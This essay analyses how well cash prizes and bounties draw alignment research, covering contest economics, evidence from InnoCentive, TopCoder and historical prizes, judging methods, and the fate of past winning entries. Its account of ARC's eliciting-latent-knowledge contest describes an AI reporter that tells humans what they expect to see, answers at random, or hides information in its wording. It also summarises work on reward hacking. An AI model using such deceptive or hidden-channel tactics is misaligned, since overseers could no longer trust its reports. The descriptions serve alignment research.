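In the standard model, called a Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock, your chance of winning is your share of everything the entrants spend, counting time as money. If you spend $200 and your rivals spend $800 between them, you have a 20 percent chance.

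Suppose you spend *x*, your rivals spend *T* in total, and the prize is *V*. You expect to gain *V* × *x*/(*x* + *T*) − *x*. You should keep spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to your expected winnings, which happens when *V* × *T*/(*x* + *T*)² = 1. If all *n* entrants are equally able, they all spend the same amount, so *T* = (*n* − 1)*x*. Each of them then spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². For a single prize of $5,000, this gives:

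| Entrants | Each spends | All spend together | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1,250 | $2,500 | $1,250 |
| 10 | $450 | $4,500 | $50 |
| 40 | $122 | $4,875 | $3 |

The bottom row resembles the first round of the AI Alignment Prize, which offered $5,000 and drew over 40 entries, although its organisers divided the money. In that row, the sponsor gets almost $5,000 worth of work, but split into 40 pieces of about $122 each. Someone who values their time at $30 an hour would put in about four hours, which might be enough to write up an idea they already had. With two entrants, each would put in about a week.

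An expected gain of $3 is also worth less than the time most people would spend reading the rules. On this model, a contest with 40 entrants has too many for entering to be worthwhile.

In the model, somebody always wins, but a theory problem may have no answer, or one that the entrants can't find. Suppose they believe there is a one in four chance that the sponsor will pay anybody, however hard they work. They should then treat the $5,000 prize as worth $1,250, and 40 entrants would spend about $30 each.

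### Why people depart from the model

People in laboratory contests often spend too much. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* describes a series of experiments in which the participants together spent more than the prize was worth. In one experiment, this was especially common when the prize was small.

Overconfidence is one possible reason. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) models entrants who multiply the effect of their own effort by λ when they estimate their chances. In the simplest version, each of *n* entrants competing for a prize *V* spends *V* × λ(*n* − 1)/(λ + *n* − 1)². If 40 people compete for $5,000 and each thinks their work counts double, each spends $232 and together they spend about $9,280, nearly twice the prize.

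With only two entrants, the same mistake reduces each entrant's spending from $1,250 to $1,111, because both think they are comfortably ahead. Further overconfidence reduces effort once λ is greater than *n* − 1. Overconfidence may therefore benefit a sponsor with many entrants, but probably not one with two or three.

Alignment researchers also have reasons to enter that the model leaves out. A losing blog post can still attract readers or help its author get a job, and Turner had developed whitelisting partly for a job application and a statistics course. These benefits should increase effort beyond what the cash alone would justify. But laboratory participants have already joined the experiment and know that someone will win, so their overspending is weak evidence of whether a theorist will start on a problem that may be impossible.

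### Outsiders and posted scientific problems

The best evidence on who solves posted problems comes from InnoCentive, a company that began inside the drug maker Eli Lilly. It posts scientific problems for other firms, which pay a cash award if they accept a solution. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 of these problems from 26 firms. The firms' own scientists had already failed to solve most of them.

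The awards ranged from $2,000 to $105,000, with a median of $25,000. On average, about 241 people opened the full statement of a problem and 10 submitted a solution. The firms considered 49 of the problems (29.5 percent) solved.

Jeppesen and Lakhani also surveyed people who had submitted solutions and received 320 complete replies, 39 of them from winners. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how far the problem was from their own field. Each step further away raised the odds of winning by 3.3 percent, after allowing for hours worked and other factors. They argue that outsiders bring methods that specialists haven't considered. In one case, a physicist used electromagnetism to solve what a firm had thought was a chemistry problem.

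They also found that women were more likely to win, and suggest this is because women are more often outside the scientific establishment. Of the 113 women who submitted solutions, 8 percent won, compared with 5.7 percent of the 880 men. This is weak evidence because only nine women won. The result for distant fields is also uncertain, because respondents rated the distance themselves and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out people who had worked in teams.

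The survey also found that almost three quarters of winners had based their solution partly or wholly on an earlier one, their own or somebody else's. Elad Hazan similarly won $500 from ARC with an existing paper. A posted prize seems well suited to finding people who already have something they can use or adapt, provided they can understand the question. InnoCentive's problem statements were two or three pages long and written for a wide range of scientists, but an outsider could not have prepared for the ALTER prize by reading three pages.

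The awards paid poorly for original work. If the solved problems carried average awards, submissions earned about $885 on average. Respondents, 65 percent of whom had PhDs, reported spending an average of 43 hours on theirs, which works out to about $21 an hour. Winners reported an average of 112 hours and other entrants 33.

### Whether more money makes an answer more likely

People who had read an InnoCentive problem were less likely to submit a solution if the award was large. Jeppesen and Lakhani think this is because firms offered more for harder problems. If so, comparing large awards with small ones can't show the effect of the money, because the problems also differed in difficulty.

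Bounties on programming questions and software bugs raise the same difficulty. People tend to offer money for questions that have gone unanswered and bugs that nobody has bothered to fix. The success rate could be low even if every bounty made a solution more likely, or high because sponsors chose problems that someone was about to solve anyway.

To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to randomly assign prizes to some questions and not others, or find a case where something unrelated to difficulty decided which questions got a prize. No alignment sponsor has done this. ARC's matrix questions went unsolved with prizes of $5,000 each, but nobody knows whether $50,000 would have made a difference.

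### How extra entrants affect the best answer

In the Tullock model, each new entrant makes the others try a little less. But a sponsor who needs only one good answer may still want more entrants, since each adds another chance of an exceptional one.

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) measured both effects at TopCoder, a company that runs programming competitions. TopCoder divided contestants into groups, usually of 15 to 20 people, gave them the same problems and 75 minutes to solve them, and scored the answers automatically. Group sizes varied, largely because some people signed up and didn't appear, so the researchers could compare larger and smaller groups working on the same problem, after allowing for differences in skill. The data covered 645 problems and 9,661 contests, where a contest is one group's work on one problem.

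The table shows how many points each extra contestant raised or lowered a group's scores. The average score was about 283, and the average best score was about 314.

| Type of problem | Change in average score | Change in best score |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| Problems from one field, such as geometry | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems that combine several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Extra rivals lowered the average score on both single-field problems and problems that combined several fields. The best score also fell on single-field problems, which usually had a standard method of solution. On problems that combined several fields, where the approach was less clear, the best score rose slightly, though the estimates are uncertain enough that the true gain could be zero.

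Rivalry had this effect even in contests with no cash prize, where each extra contestant lowered the average score by 5.7 points. Contestants also cared about their public ratings, which employers such as Google and Facebook used. TopCoder's managers saw little difference in performance when they offered cash.

Open problems in alignment theory are more like the problems that combine several fields, in that nobody knows which approach will work, so sponsors probably shouldn't worry much about having too many entrants. But nearly all of TopCoder's groups had at least 15 people, more than entered either of the last two rounds of the AI Alignment Prize. TopCoder's staff also knew that every problem had a solution.

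An invented example shows how much this second difference matters. Suppose each entrant has an independent 2 percent chance of solving a problem that has an answer. Ten entrants have an 18 percent chance between them, and 40 have a 55 percent chance. If the chance that an answer exists is only 50 percent, those figures fall by half. The failure of all 40 would then reduce the chance that an answer exists from 50 percent to about 31 percent, so the sponsor would learn something even without a winner. But a sponsor can't make this calculation without knowing how many people tried, and someone who gives up after a week usually doesn't tell anyone.

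### Medals and money

*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) uses data on the annual shows of the Royal Agricultural Society of England from 1839 to 1939. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and implements, and the society made 1,986 awards. It announced most of the prizes a year in advance and tested the entries, sometimes on working farms.

Over the whole century, doubling the prize money for a type of machine was associated with about 7 percent more entries, and each extra medal with about 12 percent more. The number of cash prizes mattered more than their size. Doubling the number without changing the average value was associated with 23 percent more entries, while a higher average value was associated with slightly fewer.

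As with InnoCentive, these figures could be misleading if the society offered prizes where inventors were already busy. But from 1856 to 1872, it rotated its prizes among three groups of machinery on a fixed three-year schedule, so the timing didn't depend on which machines were improving fastest. In those years, each extra medal was associated with 8 percent more patents in the same category, and with 18 percent more patents that inventors later paid £50 to keep in force, which suggests those patents were valuable. Doubling the prize money was associated with less than 1 percent more patents.

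This is the best available evidence that advertised prizes produce new work, but it has weaknesses. Brunt and colleagues found no clear effect on patents over the full century. The society often offered medals and money for the same machines, so their effects are hard to separate. It also announced only 16 gold medals in the years studied. Inventors may also have timed their patents to fit the shows.

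Some inventors may have moved from one kind of machine to another. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas concluded in their 2011 working paper that such switching could not explain the increase, but in the published version (2012) they said it could explain part of it. A prize on one alignment problem might similarly draw people away from another. This would be a serious drawback in a field with few theorists, although a sponsor might be happy with it if the new problem were more important.

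A typical cash award covered only about a third of the sale price of one machine, so it can't have paid for much of the development. Winners benefited mainly from publicity, because the shows had a median attendance of 100,000 and farmers trusted the society's judgement. A new alignment sponsor can make a medal cheaply, but it won't carry much prestige until people respect the judges. The organisers of the AI Alignment Prize wanted to offer more prestige but didn't know how. The finding about the number of prizes may be easier to apply, and it supports offering several modest awards rather than one large one.

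Prizes can also attract the wrong inventions. *Prestige and Profit* looks at several thousand awards that the Royal Society of Arts offered between 1750 and 1850. Inventors whose work was commercially valuable typically patented it and ignored the prizes. Nobody can patent a theorem, so theory prizes don't lose entries to patents. But they do compete with salaries, because the people most able to win may already have well-paid research jobs.

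The agricultural society sometimes offered prizes for things nobody could supply. According to Nesta, a British innovation foundation, it offered £1,000 in 1852 for a fertiliser as good as Peruvian guano at around £5 a ton. Nobody won, although the prize was twice what the society offered four years later for a steam-powered plough.

### When the payment is very small

All of these studies concern prizes large enough to notice. *Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) tested much smaller sums on 160 students at the University of Haifa. Every student received 60 shekels (about $17) for taking a 50-question reasoning test. One group of 40 received nothing more, and the other three received 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels (about 3, 29 or 86 cents) for each correct answer.

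Students paid 3 cents an answer did worse than those paid nothing extra, while those paid 29 cents did better than both groups. Tripling the rate to 86 cents made almost no further difference. According to Decision Science News, the median score was 24 at 3 cents and 37 at 29 cents, a difference of 13 questions. The gap between the lower and upper quartiles among students paid 29 cents was also 13 questions, so attracting the right people may matter as much as paying them the right amount.

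According to Dessi and Rustichini (2011), Gneezy and Rustichini favoured the interpretation that people infer what an activity is for from the payment. Students who receive only the fixed fee may feel they have agreed to try their best. Students offered 3 cents an answer start to ask whether each question is worth 3 cents.

Employers may not expect this. The researchers asked 53 other students to choose whether to pay a test-taker 0.1 shekels per answer or nothing, and promised them 1 shekel for every answer that person got right. The vast majority wrongly expected the small payment to produce better results.

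A $500 bounty is much larger than 3 cents, but very small compared with the months of work a hard conjecture may need. The closest alignment example is Ruthenis's offer of $5 to $100 for objections to a research agenda. Someone who would have left a critical comment for free might decide that $5 isn't enough to write one. The experiment doesn't show that this happens, because the students had already agreed to take the test and would have lost their fee if they left early. A theorist who finds a bounty insulting can ignore the money and work on the problem anyway.

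There is also some evidence that paying people for a task can reduce their interest in it later. Gneezy and Rustichini describe a 1971 experiment by the psychologist Edward Deci, in which students played with a puzzle in three sessions. Deci paid one group for solving it in the second session only. In the third, that group spent less time on the puzzle than students he had never paid. Later experiments found no such effect when people learned about the reward only after finishing, and found that praise increased interest. If this applied to researchers, unexpected awards for finished work would be safer than advertised prizes, though they can't cause the work they reward. But a puzzle session is a poor model of a research career, and Kosoy and Garrabrant both kept publishing after receiving money from the AI Alignment Prize.

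### How research topics grow after a prize

A prize might also help by drawing attention to a subject after the award. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, looked for this effect in data on 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each winner to the topics on which the winner had published at least 10 papers, which gave 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines.

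They then matched every prizewinning topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown at the same rate for the previous 10 years. The matching covered six measures, including the number of papers, citations and new researchers. Ten years after the award, the prizewinning topics were producing 40 percent more papers a year than their matches, receiving 33 percent more citations and attracting 37 percent more new researchers.

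These differences are large, but only about 60 percent of the prizewinning topics outgrew their matches. The matching also can't rule out that the experts on prize committees may have recognised promising topics before their growth showed up in the data. Two topics could have identical histories even though everyone in the field knew that one had just had a breakthrough. Jin and colleagues therefore describe the relationship as statistical and do not claim that prizes cause growth.

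Prize money appeared to matter little. The extra growth in citations was only about 1.9 percent larger for topics whose prizes included cash. Prizes for recent work were associated with much larger increases. Differences in funding from the US National Institutes of Health didn't explain the growth either, at least among the 2,853 topics where this could be checked.

The result probably applies least to small alignment prizes. The sample consists of established awards such as the Turing Award, and it includes a topic only if the winner had written at least 10 papers on it. Most alignment prizes rewarded a single post or paper and were known mainly to people already in the field, so they were unlikely to draw many newcomers.

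### Cheap AI labour

AI models have made some theoretical work much cheaper, which could increase the number of people who compete for a prize. In the Tullock model, if each person must first spend a fixed amount, for example to learn the background and produce a first draft, people should keep entering until their expected gain falls to that amount. With a prize of *V* and *n* entrants, the expected gain is *V*/*n*². If getting started costs $50, a $5,000 prize attracts 10 people. If AI reduces the cost to 50 cents, it attracts 100.

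The entrants' later spending rises only from $4,500 to $4,950, so the sponsor has ten times as many entries to judge for about the same total spending. But each dollar may buy far more work, and when the best approach to a problem is unknown, 100 independent attempts could be much more useful than 10. They would be less useful if everyone gave the problem to the same model and got similar answers.

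Unequal access to AI could also push people out. Suppose two equally able entrants can produce each unit of work for less than half what it costs you. In the model, your best choice is then to spend nothing, however large the prize, because even your first dollar would bring back less than a dollar in expected winnings. A prize meant to find new human researchers could therefore go to whoever runs AI models most cheaply.

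The alignment prizes provide only a little evidence so far. People used AI to improve the constant in the natural latents theorem without any prize. When the work takes this little effort and a computer can check the result, a clear statement of the problem may be enough to get people to work on it.

Harder problems are still expensive, because someone has to pay for the failed attempts, as Epoch AI did with the Erdős conjectures. A $500 bounty on such problems would make sense only to someone who could tell in advance which ones a model would solve.

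## Judging entries, partial credit and changes to the problem

Extra entries help a sponsor only if somebody can tell which ones are good. Alignment sponsors have judged entries by scoring them against criteria, searching for a counterexample to each proposal, and checking proofs. The method affects what people can win money for and what they can dispute afterwards.

### Scoring entries against criteria

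AI Alignment Awards at first mistakenly posted outdated rules for its two essay contests. Under those rules, 25 percent of the score was for showing an understanding of a core problem, 50 percent for explaining how the proposal addressed that problem or otherwise advanced alignment, and 25 percent for explaining the proposal's limitations. About 10 undergraduate and graduate students would grade the essays without knowing who wrote them, and any essay that scored at least 85 would go to about five senior researchers. It isn't clear whether the replacement rules kept the same weights.

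Under the old weights, an essay with full marks for understanding and limitations needed only 35 of the 50 marks for its proposal to advance. An essay with a perfect proposal that didn't mention limitations would score at most 75 and be eliminated. All three criteria concern how well the entrant understands and explains things, not whether the proposal would work, which suits a search for talent.

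Judges can give a high score to a clear account of an idea that will probably fail, and miss a good idea that is badly explained or unfamiliar to them. Losing entrants also can't tell from a score what was wrong with their entries. ALTER, where an entry needed 12 points out of 16, kept the scores private.

After correcting the rules, the organisers said that junior researchers would screen entries first if there were many. Screening saves the senior judges time, but they never see an idea that the screeners misunderstand. According to AI Alignment Awards, the first-round judges were Thomas Larsen, Lauro Langosco, David Udell and Peter Barnett. The organisers had originally listed Langosco, first author of the paper behind the goal misgeneralization contest, alongside the senior judges.

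### The dispute over the panel

A machine learning researcher skimmed the publication records of the four judges on the original list and found only one first-author paper at a top machine learning conference among them. The researcher expected them to judge well, but thought outsiders would conclude that the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars and couldn't find one senior machine learning researcher willing to take part. Another researcher, Sam Bowman, agreed and thought the large sums and subjective criteria made the impression worse. He was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks that larger language models do worse at, and thought it had partly avoided the problem by using a more precise rubric, a larger panel and outside reviewers.

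The organisers replied that few people had thought much about these two problems and that they had chosen judges who had. They agreed that precise criteria and a diverse panel were better, other things being equal, but thought that many core alignment problems, including these two, were not yet defined well enough for precise criteria. The first critic was unconvinced, and guessed that more than 60 percent of people in their lab would take the prize as a sign that alignment researchers knew nothing about machine learning, dismissed academia, or something similar.

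A researcher who had worked on corrigibility was more worried about the results than about appearances. The researcher associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that alignment needs a scientific revolution, wondered how they would judge less radical proposals, and offered to join the panel. The organisers had invited suggestions for more judges, but the second-round panel consisted of three of the original four.

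Some less radical entries won, including those from Perez's team and Nelson, but the published comments on both came from Ngo, not Soares or Wentworth. The organisers didn't publish the losing entries, so outsiders can't tell whether the panel rejected similar work.

The organisers had a good reason not to use precise criteria, but the lack of them made the choice of judges more important. If nobody can define a problem precisely, entrants have to satisfy the judges' own understanding of it.

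### Searching for a counterexample

ARC's 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge judged entries by a test that lets losing entrants see why they lost. ARC imagines a camera filming a room that contains a diamond. One AI model, the predictor, predicts what the video will show next. A second, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

Engineers want a reporter that translates the information inside the predictor. They might instead get a "human simulator", which gives the answer a person would give after watching the video. If a thief puts a screen in front of the camera showing the diamond in place, the predictor may contain the information that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator will answer that it is still there. The two kinds of reporter give the same answer wherever people can reliably check it, so training on those answers can't distinguish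 between them.

An entrant proposes a way to train the reporter, and a judge tries to describe a case in which that training would produce a human simulator. The proposal stands until the judge finds such a case, even an unlikely one. ARC had already listed nine features the case might have, for example that the human simulator is much simpler and faster than an honest translator. To win at least $5,000, a proposal had to work despite all nine, so the judge would need to add something new to defeat it.

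A proposal that failed could still win money because ARC was paying people to find the next difficulty. A proposal that survives the known counterexamples helps to do that, even if a new counterexample then defeats it. ARC also offered prizes for proposals that came with their own new counterexample, so an entrant could win by showing that a whole category of solutions fails.

Some entrants suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. If a fake picture hides the theft of the diamond, the video is identical to one in which the diamond is safe. A human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, but an honest reporter doesn't. However, a dishonest reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among answers that fit the video. ARC's list already covered this trick, so the best of these entries received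 only a $1,000 honourable mention.

Other entrants suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers help another AI model with some task. A reporter could cheat by hiding information in its choice of words, and ARC gave honourable mentions to entries that failed for this reason. Some proposals blocked this by removing the wording and requiring answers to be consistent with one another. ARC could defeat these only by assuming that a reporter could hide information in facts that nothing else constrains, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. It considered this a substantial extra assumption, so these entries won prizes.

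Whether a prize was $1,000 or at least $5,000 therefore depended on ARC's view of whether an assumption was new. For one group of proposals, ARC found a counterexample with the same structure as an old one, though not technically the same, and called the prize decision ambiguous. ARC acknowledged making many fuzzy judgement calls and said it didn't have time to correct its mistakes.

A counterexample is decisive only if both sides agree on exactly what the proposal is, and entrants sometimes disputed that one applied to their proposals. One entrant posted two outline proposals in the comments on ARC's announcement to find out why the existing counterexamples ruled them out. Another had proposed training a model to work backwards from a question and answer to the predictor's internal state, then choosing whichever answer best explained the actual state. This entrant thought ARC had wrongly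 grouped the idea with proposals that random answers defeat. Someone from ARC replied that it was in a different group, then admitted that they might have misunderstood it, described another way it could fail and asked for a precise description. The entrant supplied one, but ARC found that important details were still missing.

The test can also reject methods that would work in practice but fail in a contrived case. One commenter argued that demanding a solution for every possible predictor excludes the most promising approaches, which need to assume some structure. Mark Xu of ARC put the chance of solving the problem in full at perhaps one in three, and didn't want to relax it until a counterexample revealed a fundamental obstacle. A proposal may also survive only because the judges failed to find a counterexample.

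A single counterexample can rule out a whole group of entries, which saves a lot of work. ARC's summary covered about 90 percent of the 197 proposals this way, so most losing entrants could find out why they had lost.

### What the proof bounties left to the sponsors

Most of these arguments disappear if a sponsor states exactly what somebody must prove. The terms of Wentworth and Lorell's two natural latents bounties ruled out several disputes. The bound on the errors had to hold for large errors too, so nobody could claim $500 for an approximation that worked only for tiny ones. In the first bounty, the bound also had to shrink to zero along with ε, with a possible exception for extra error that averages out over many systems. That would normally exclude a bound such as ε plus one bit. Proofs had to be about as rigorous as the sponsors' own posts. This was convenient for entrants but could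 let a flawed proof through, since Harwood and Gillen needed about 20 hours to find the flaw in the sponsors' 2025 proof.

Three other terms settled part of a question and left the rest to the sponsors:

| Term | What it settled | What the sponsors still had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable error bounds | A multiple of 2 or 3 was good enough | Whether a much larger multiple was |
| Major intermediate steps (second bounty only) | People who posted steps that a later proof relied on might share the money | How much each person had contributed |
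| Counterexamples | A disproof might earn part of the money | How much, depending on how thoroughly it ended hope of a similar theorem |

The term on intermediate steps encourages people to share partial work. Without it, someone with half a proof has a reason to hide it, because a rival could add the other half and collect the whole $500. But the sponsors said only that they "might" divide the money, so publishing was still risky. Still, on the first bounty, which had no such term, a commenter posted an outline of a possible proof because finishing it would have been too much work.

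The term on counterexamples can penalize helpful suggestions. The commenter who found a counterexample to the second conjecture also suggested how to repair the conjecture, which weakened their case for payment because it left some hope for a similar theorem. A sponsor could avoid this by offering a fixed sum for any counterexample to the conjecture as stated.

Judges who only check proofs will reward little besides finished mathematics. Most of the winning entries in the AI Alignment Awards contests would have earned nothing under this method, because they contained proposals rather than theorems.

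### Problem drift

Problem drift is a change in what counts as the problem between its announcement and the award or proof. It has happened in a contest, a threshold prize and a bounty.

De Font-Reaulx's winning entry to the goal misgeneralization contest was about "value misgeneralization". A system that predicts people's preferences badly could be trying to do what they want and still fail. The agent in the coin game had instead learned the wrong goal, and a better theory of human preferences wouldn't by itself correct that. The contest rules allowed entrants to suggest other ways to make progress, so the award was legitimate, but it doesn't show progress on the coin problem.

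In ARC's contest, the standard rose while people were still entering. If several entrants had a similar idea, ARC could post it in the comments with a counterexample that later entries also had to overcome. ARC had announced this rule in advance, and it avoided paying repeatedly for the same idea. But an idea good enough to win in January might not win in February. ARC paid an average of about $2,330 for each of the first 30 proposals and about $1,220 for each of the other 167, which included honourable mentions. The rising standard may explain some of this fall, but the later proposals may also have been weaker, and ARC said its standards had been slightly inconsistent between the two halves.

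The natural latents bounty drifted in a way that can be worked out exactly. Let *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ be the three errors of the stochastic latent, and *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ the three errors of the deterministic one. The bounty asked for a separate limit on each error: if every *a* is at most ε, then every *b* should be at most *k*ε, with *k* around 2 or 3. Lorell's Lean theorem limits the sum instead:

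*b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃ ≤ *C*(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃)

These are different requirements. Errors of 0.3, 0 and 0 have the same sum as three errors of 0.1, but the largest error is three times as big.

If every *a* is at most ε, the right side is at most 3*C*ε. Errors are never negative, so no single *b* can exceed the sum of all three, and the theorem gives separate limits with *k* = 3*C*. To go the other way, let ε be the largest *a*. If each *b* is at most *k*ε, then:

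*b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃ ≤ 3*k*ε ≤ 3*k*(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃)

Each version therefore implies the other with a constant three times as large. The change doesn't affect whether a finite constant exists, but it matters for the bounty's standard of 2ε or 3ε. The lowest announced value of *C*, 96, gives separate limits of 288ε. Because *C* can't be lower than about 1.948, this argument can't give a limit below about 5.8ε. Reaching 3ε will require limiting the errors separately or finding a better way to convert one version to the other.

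The proof came from one of the sponsors, so nobody had to decide whether it met the terms. If an outsider had submitted it, the sponsors would have had to decide whether a sum counted and whether 5313ε was "roughly" ε. The precise statements at least make the change easier to see than it would be in one of Erdős's more loosely worded problems.

### The cost of judging AI-written entries

Alignment sponsors don't appear to have published any figures on AI-written entries, so the best evidence comes from software security and academic conferences. The widely used free data-transfer program curl paid people for reporting security flaws, and in 2025 it began to receive large numbers of worthless AI-written reports. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, tried to stop them by making people declare any use of AI on a form, but after three or four reports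 they stopped admitting to it. He also banned people, but they could open new accounts. Shaming them in public helped a little. The project shut the bounty down on 1 February 2026.

The reports soon improved. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that worthless reports were no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. About 15 or 16 percent described a real vulnerability, slightly more than in 2024. Ending the payments may have driven away people who were only after money, but AI models were also getting better, and we can't tell from curl's experience how much each contributed.

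Curl's workload did not fall when the reports improved. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and still only one in six or seven identified a real vulnerability. Stenberg has also described getting more than one report a day, typically long and detailed, and spending almost all his working days on them. It can take hours to find that a detailed report is wrong, much longer than it takes to reject a careless one.

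Google had a similar problem in October 2026, when it temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty programme for open-source software. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, attributes the pause to invalid AI-generated reports that overwhelmed reviewers. Google had already warned in March about reports of imaginary bugs and trivial issues, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

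Theory conferences are in a position closer to the one an alignment sponsor would face. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Its *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new limits. The public list shows 1,665 submissions, even though STOC allowed each author at most five papers. At ICLR, a machine learning conference, submissions rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in one year.

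Some of the remedies that conferences have tried would suit a small prize better than others. ICLR allows only one paper from anyone who has never published at a major conference in the field. AI Alignment Awards, which was looking for newcomers, set no limit on entries. A prize could easily add a limit like ICLR's, though curl's experience suggests that some people would enter under several names. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements of how authors used AI. Such a requirement may work better for academics with reputations to protect than it did for curl's reporters.

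STOC also requires a 20 to 30 minute video of an author explaining the work. Watching all the videos would take around 700 hours, but a sponsor with five finalists could talk to each one. These conversations would be especially useful for scored essays, since a language model can easily produce a clear account of a problem and a proposal's limitations, which the first AI Alignment Awards rules rewarded.

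AI can help judges too. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) expects it to make reviewing faster and better, and STOC lets reviewers use language models if the authors consent. But someone still has to check the models' output. On the second natural latents bounty, a commenter posted an AI model's attempt at the missing step in a counterexample without verifying it, saying they were tired of searching such output for hidden mistakes.

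For mathematical bounties, a sponsor can shift most of the work of judging to entrants by accepting only proofs written in Lean. If 30 people each submitted a plausible but wrong proof, and each proof took 20 hours to refute, as the 2025 proof did, judging a $500 bounty would take 600 hours. With Lean, a computer would reject the invalid proofs, and the sponsor would only have to check that the remaining ones proved the right statement.

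## What became of the 2017–2018 winning entries

Most of the 17 winning entries in the AI Alignment Prize led to further work. In many cases the winners did that work themselves, which is weaker evidence that anyone else needed the entry.

### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives names to the four ways in which optimising a proxy can fail to serve the goal. It illustrates them with height and skill at basketball:

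- Regressional: a high score is partly noise. Height helps, but the tallest person available probably isn't the best player.
- Extremal: the relationship fails at the extremes. The tallest person on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. Practising basketball won't make you taller.
- Adversarial: other people exploit the proxy. Aspiring players might lie about their height.

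The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Suppose the goal and the noise are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. If the highest-scoring option is 4 points above average, its true value is about 2 points above average. It is still the best choice, and the remedy is to expect less from it. If the problem is extremal, the highest-scoring option may be a bad choice, and it is safer to pick a good option from the range where the proxy is known to work.

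Garrabrant reported in MIRI's *New paper* (2018) that David Manheim had helped turn the post into a more detailed paper. Manheim explained that they left out AI-specific concerns, partly because it was hard to agree on them and partly to interest a wider audience. In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, Krakovna and Kumar (2019) mapped problems in specifying an AI system's purpose onto the categories. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used the categories to interpret experiments in which language models optimised an imperfect reward model. As the optimisation continued, performance on a more reliable measure first rose and then fell.

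The names are still used, though sometimes loosely. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) sorts the failures of coding agents into regressional, extremal and causal kinds, but defines them differently from Garrabrant. Its detector would work just as well without the taxonomy, because it learns from three yes-or-no labels on each recorded run: whether the agent received a reward, whether it exploited a loophole, and whether it had been instructed to do so.

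In separate theoretical work, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage from optimising a proxy depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. They call Goodhart's law weak if further optimisation becomes useless and strong if it becomes harmful.

Suppose a glitch replaces the rating of one product in 1,000 with a random number far higher than any genuine rating. If you choose the top-rated of a million products, you will get one with a glitch. If glitches are random, that product will be about average. If they are more common among bad products, it will probably be worse than one chosen at random. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) examines this second possibility, in which the size of the error depends on the goal. In one of its cases, optimising the proxy drives the goal towards zero. *Take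 Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the same distinctions to general-purpose AI systems.

These results classify the damage by severity, while Garrabrant classified it by cause, and the proofs don't seem to rely on his categories. The results show that researchers still care about Goodhart's law, which was famous long before the prize. The best evidence of the entry's own influence is that Krakovna, Gao and their colleagues used it.

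### Surrogate goals

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Bob may threaten to kill Alice unless she gives him money. Alice gives herself an extra, pointless goal of preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she isn't killed.

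For this to work, the sphere must be so rare that the new goal doesn't affect Alice's ordinary decisions, and Bob must believe that she really cares about it. Threatening the sphere should also be about as attractive to Bob as threatening her life. If it is much less attractive, he may keep to the original threat or punish her for making the change. If it is more attractive, she will face more extortion.

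The idea of surrogate goals predates the prize. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the name in 2017. Baumann credits Oesterheld in his post. Oesterheld won a prize in the same round for a different entry.

In 2022, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised the idea as "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how people play a game that leave every player at least as well off, however they would otherwise have played it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) extended the definition to "renegotiation", in which each side's program works out the default outcome and, if it is wasteful, the programs replace it with one that is better for everybody.

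*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which two players each dare or swerve. The table shows the payoffs to the first and second player.

| First player | Second player | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dares | Dares | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dares | Swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
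| Swerves | Dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerves | Swerves | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the original plus 2.5. This doesn't change which choices are better or by what proportion, so the players should make the same choices as before. Neither has to know or agree on what those choices would be, because no payoff falls and most rise.

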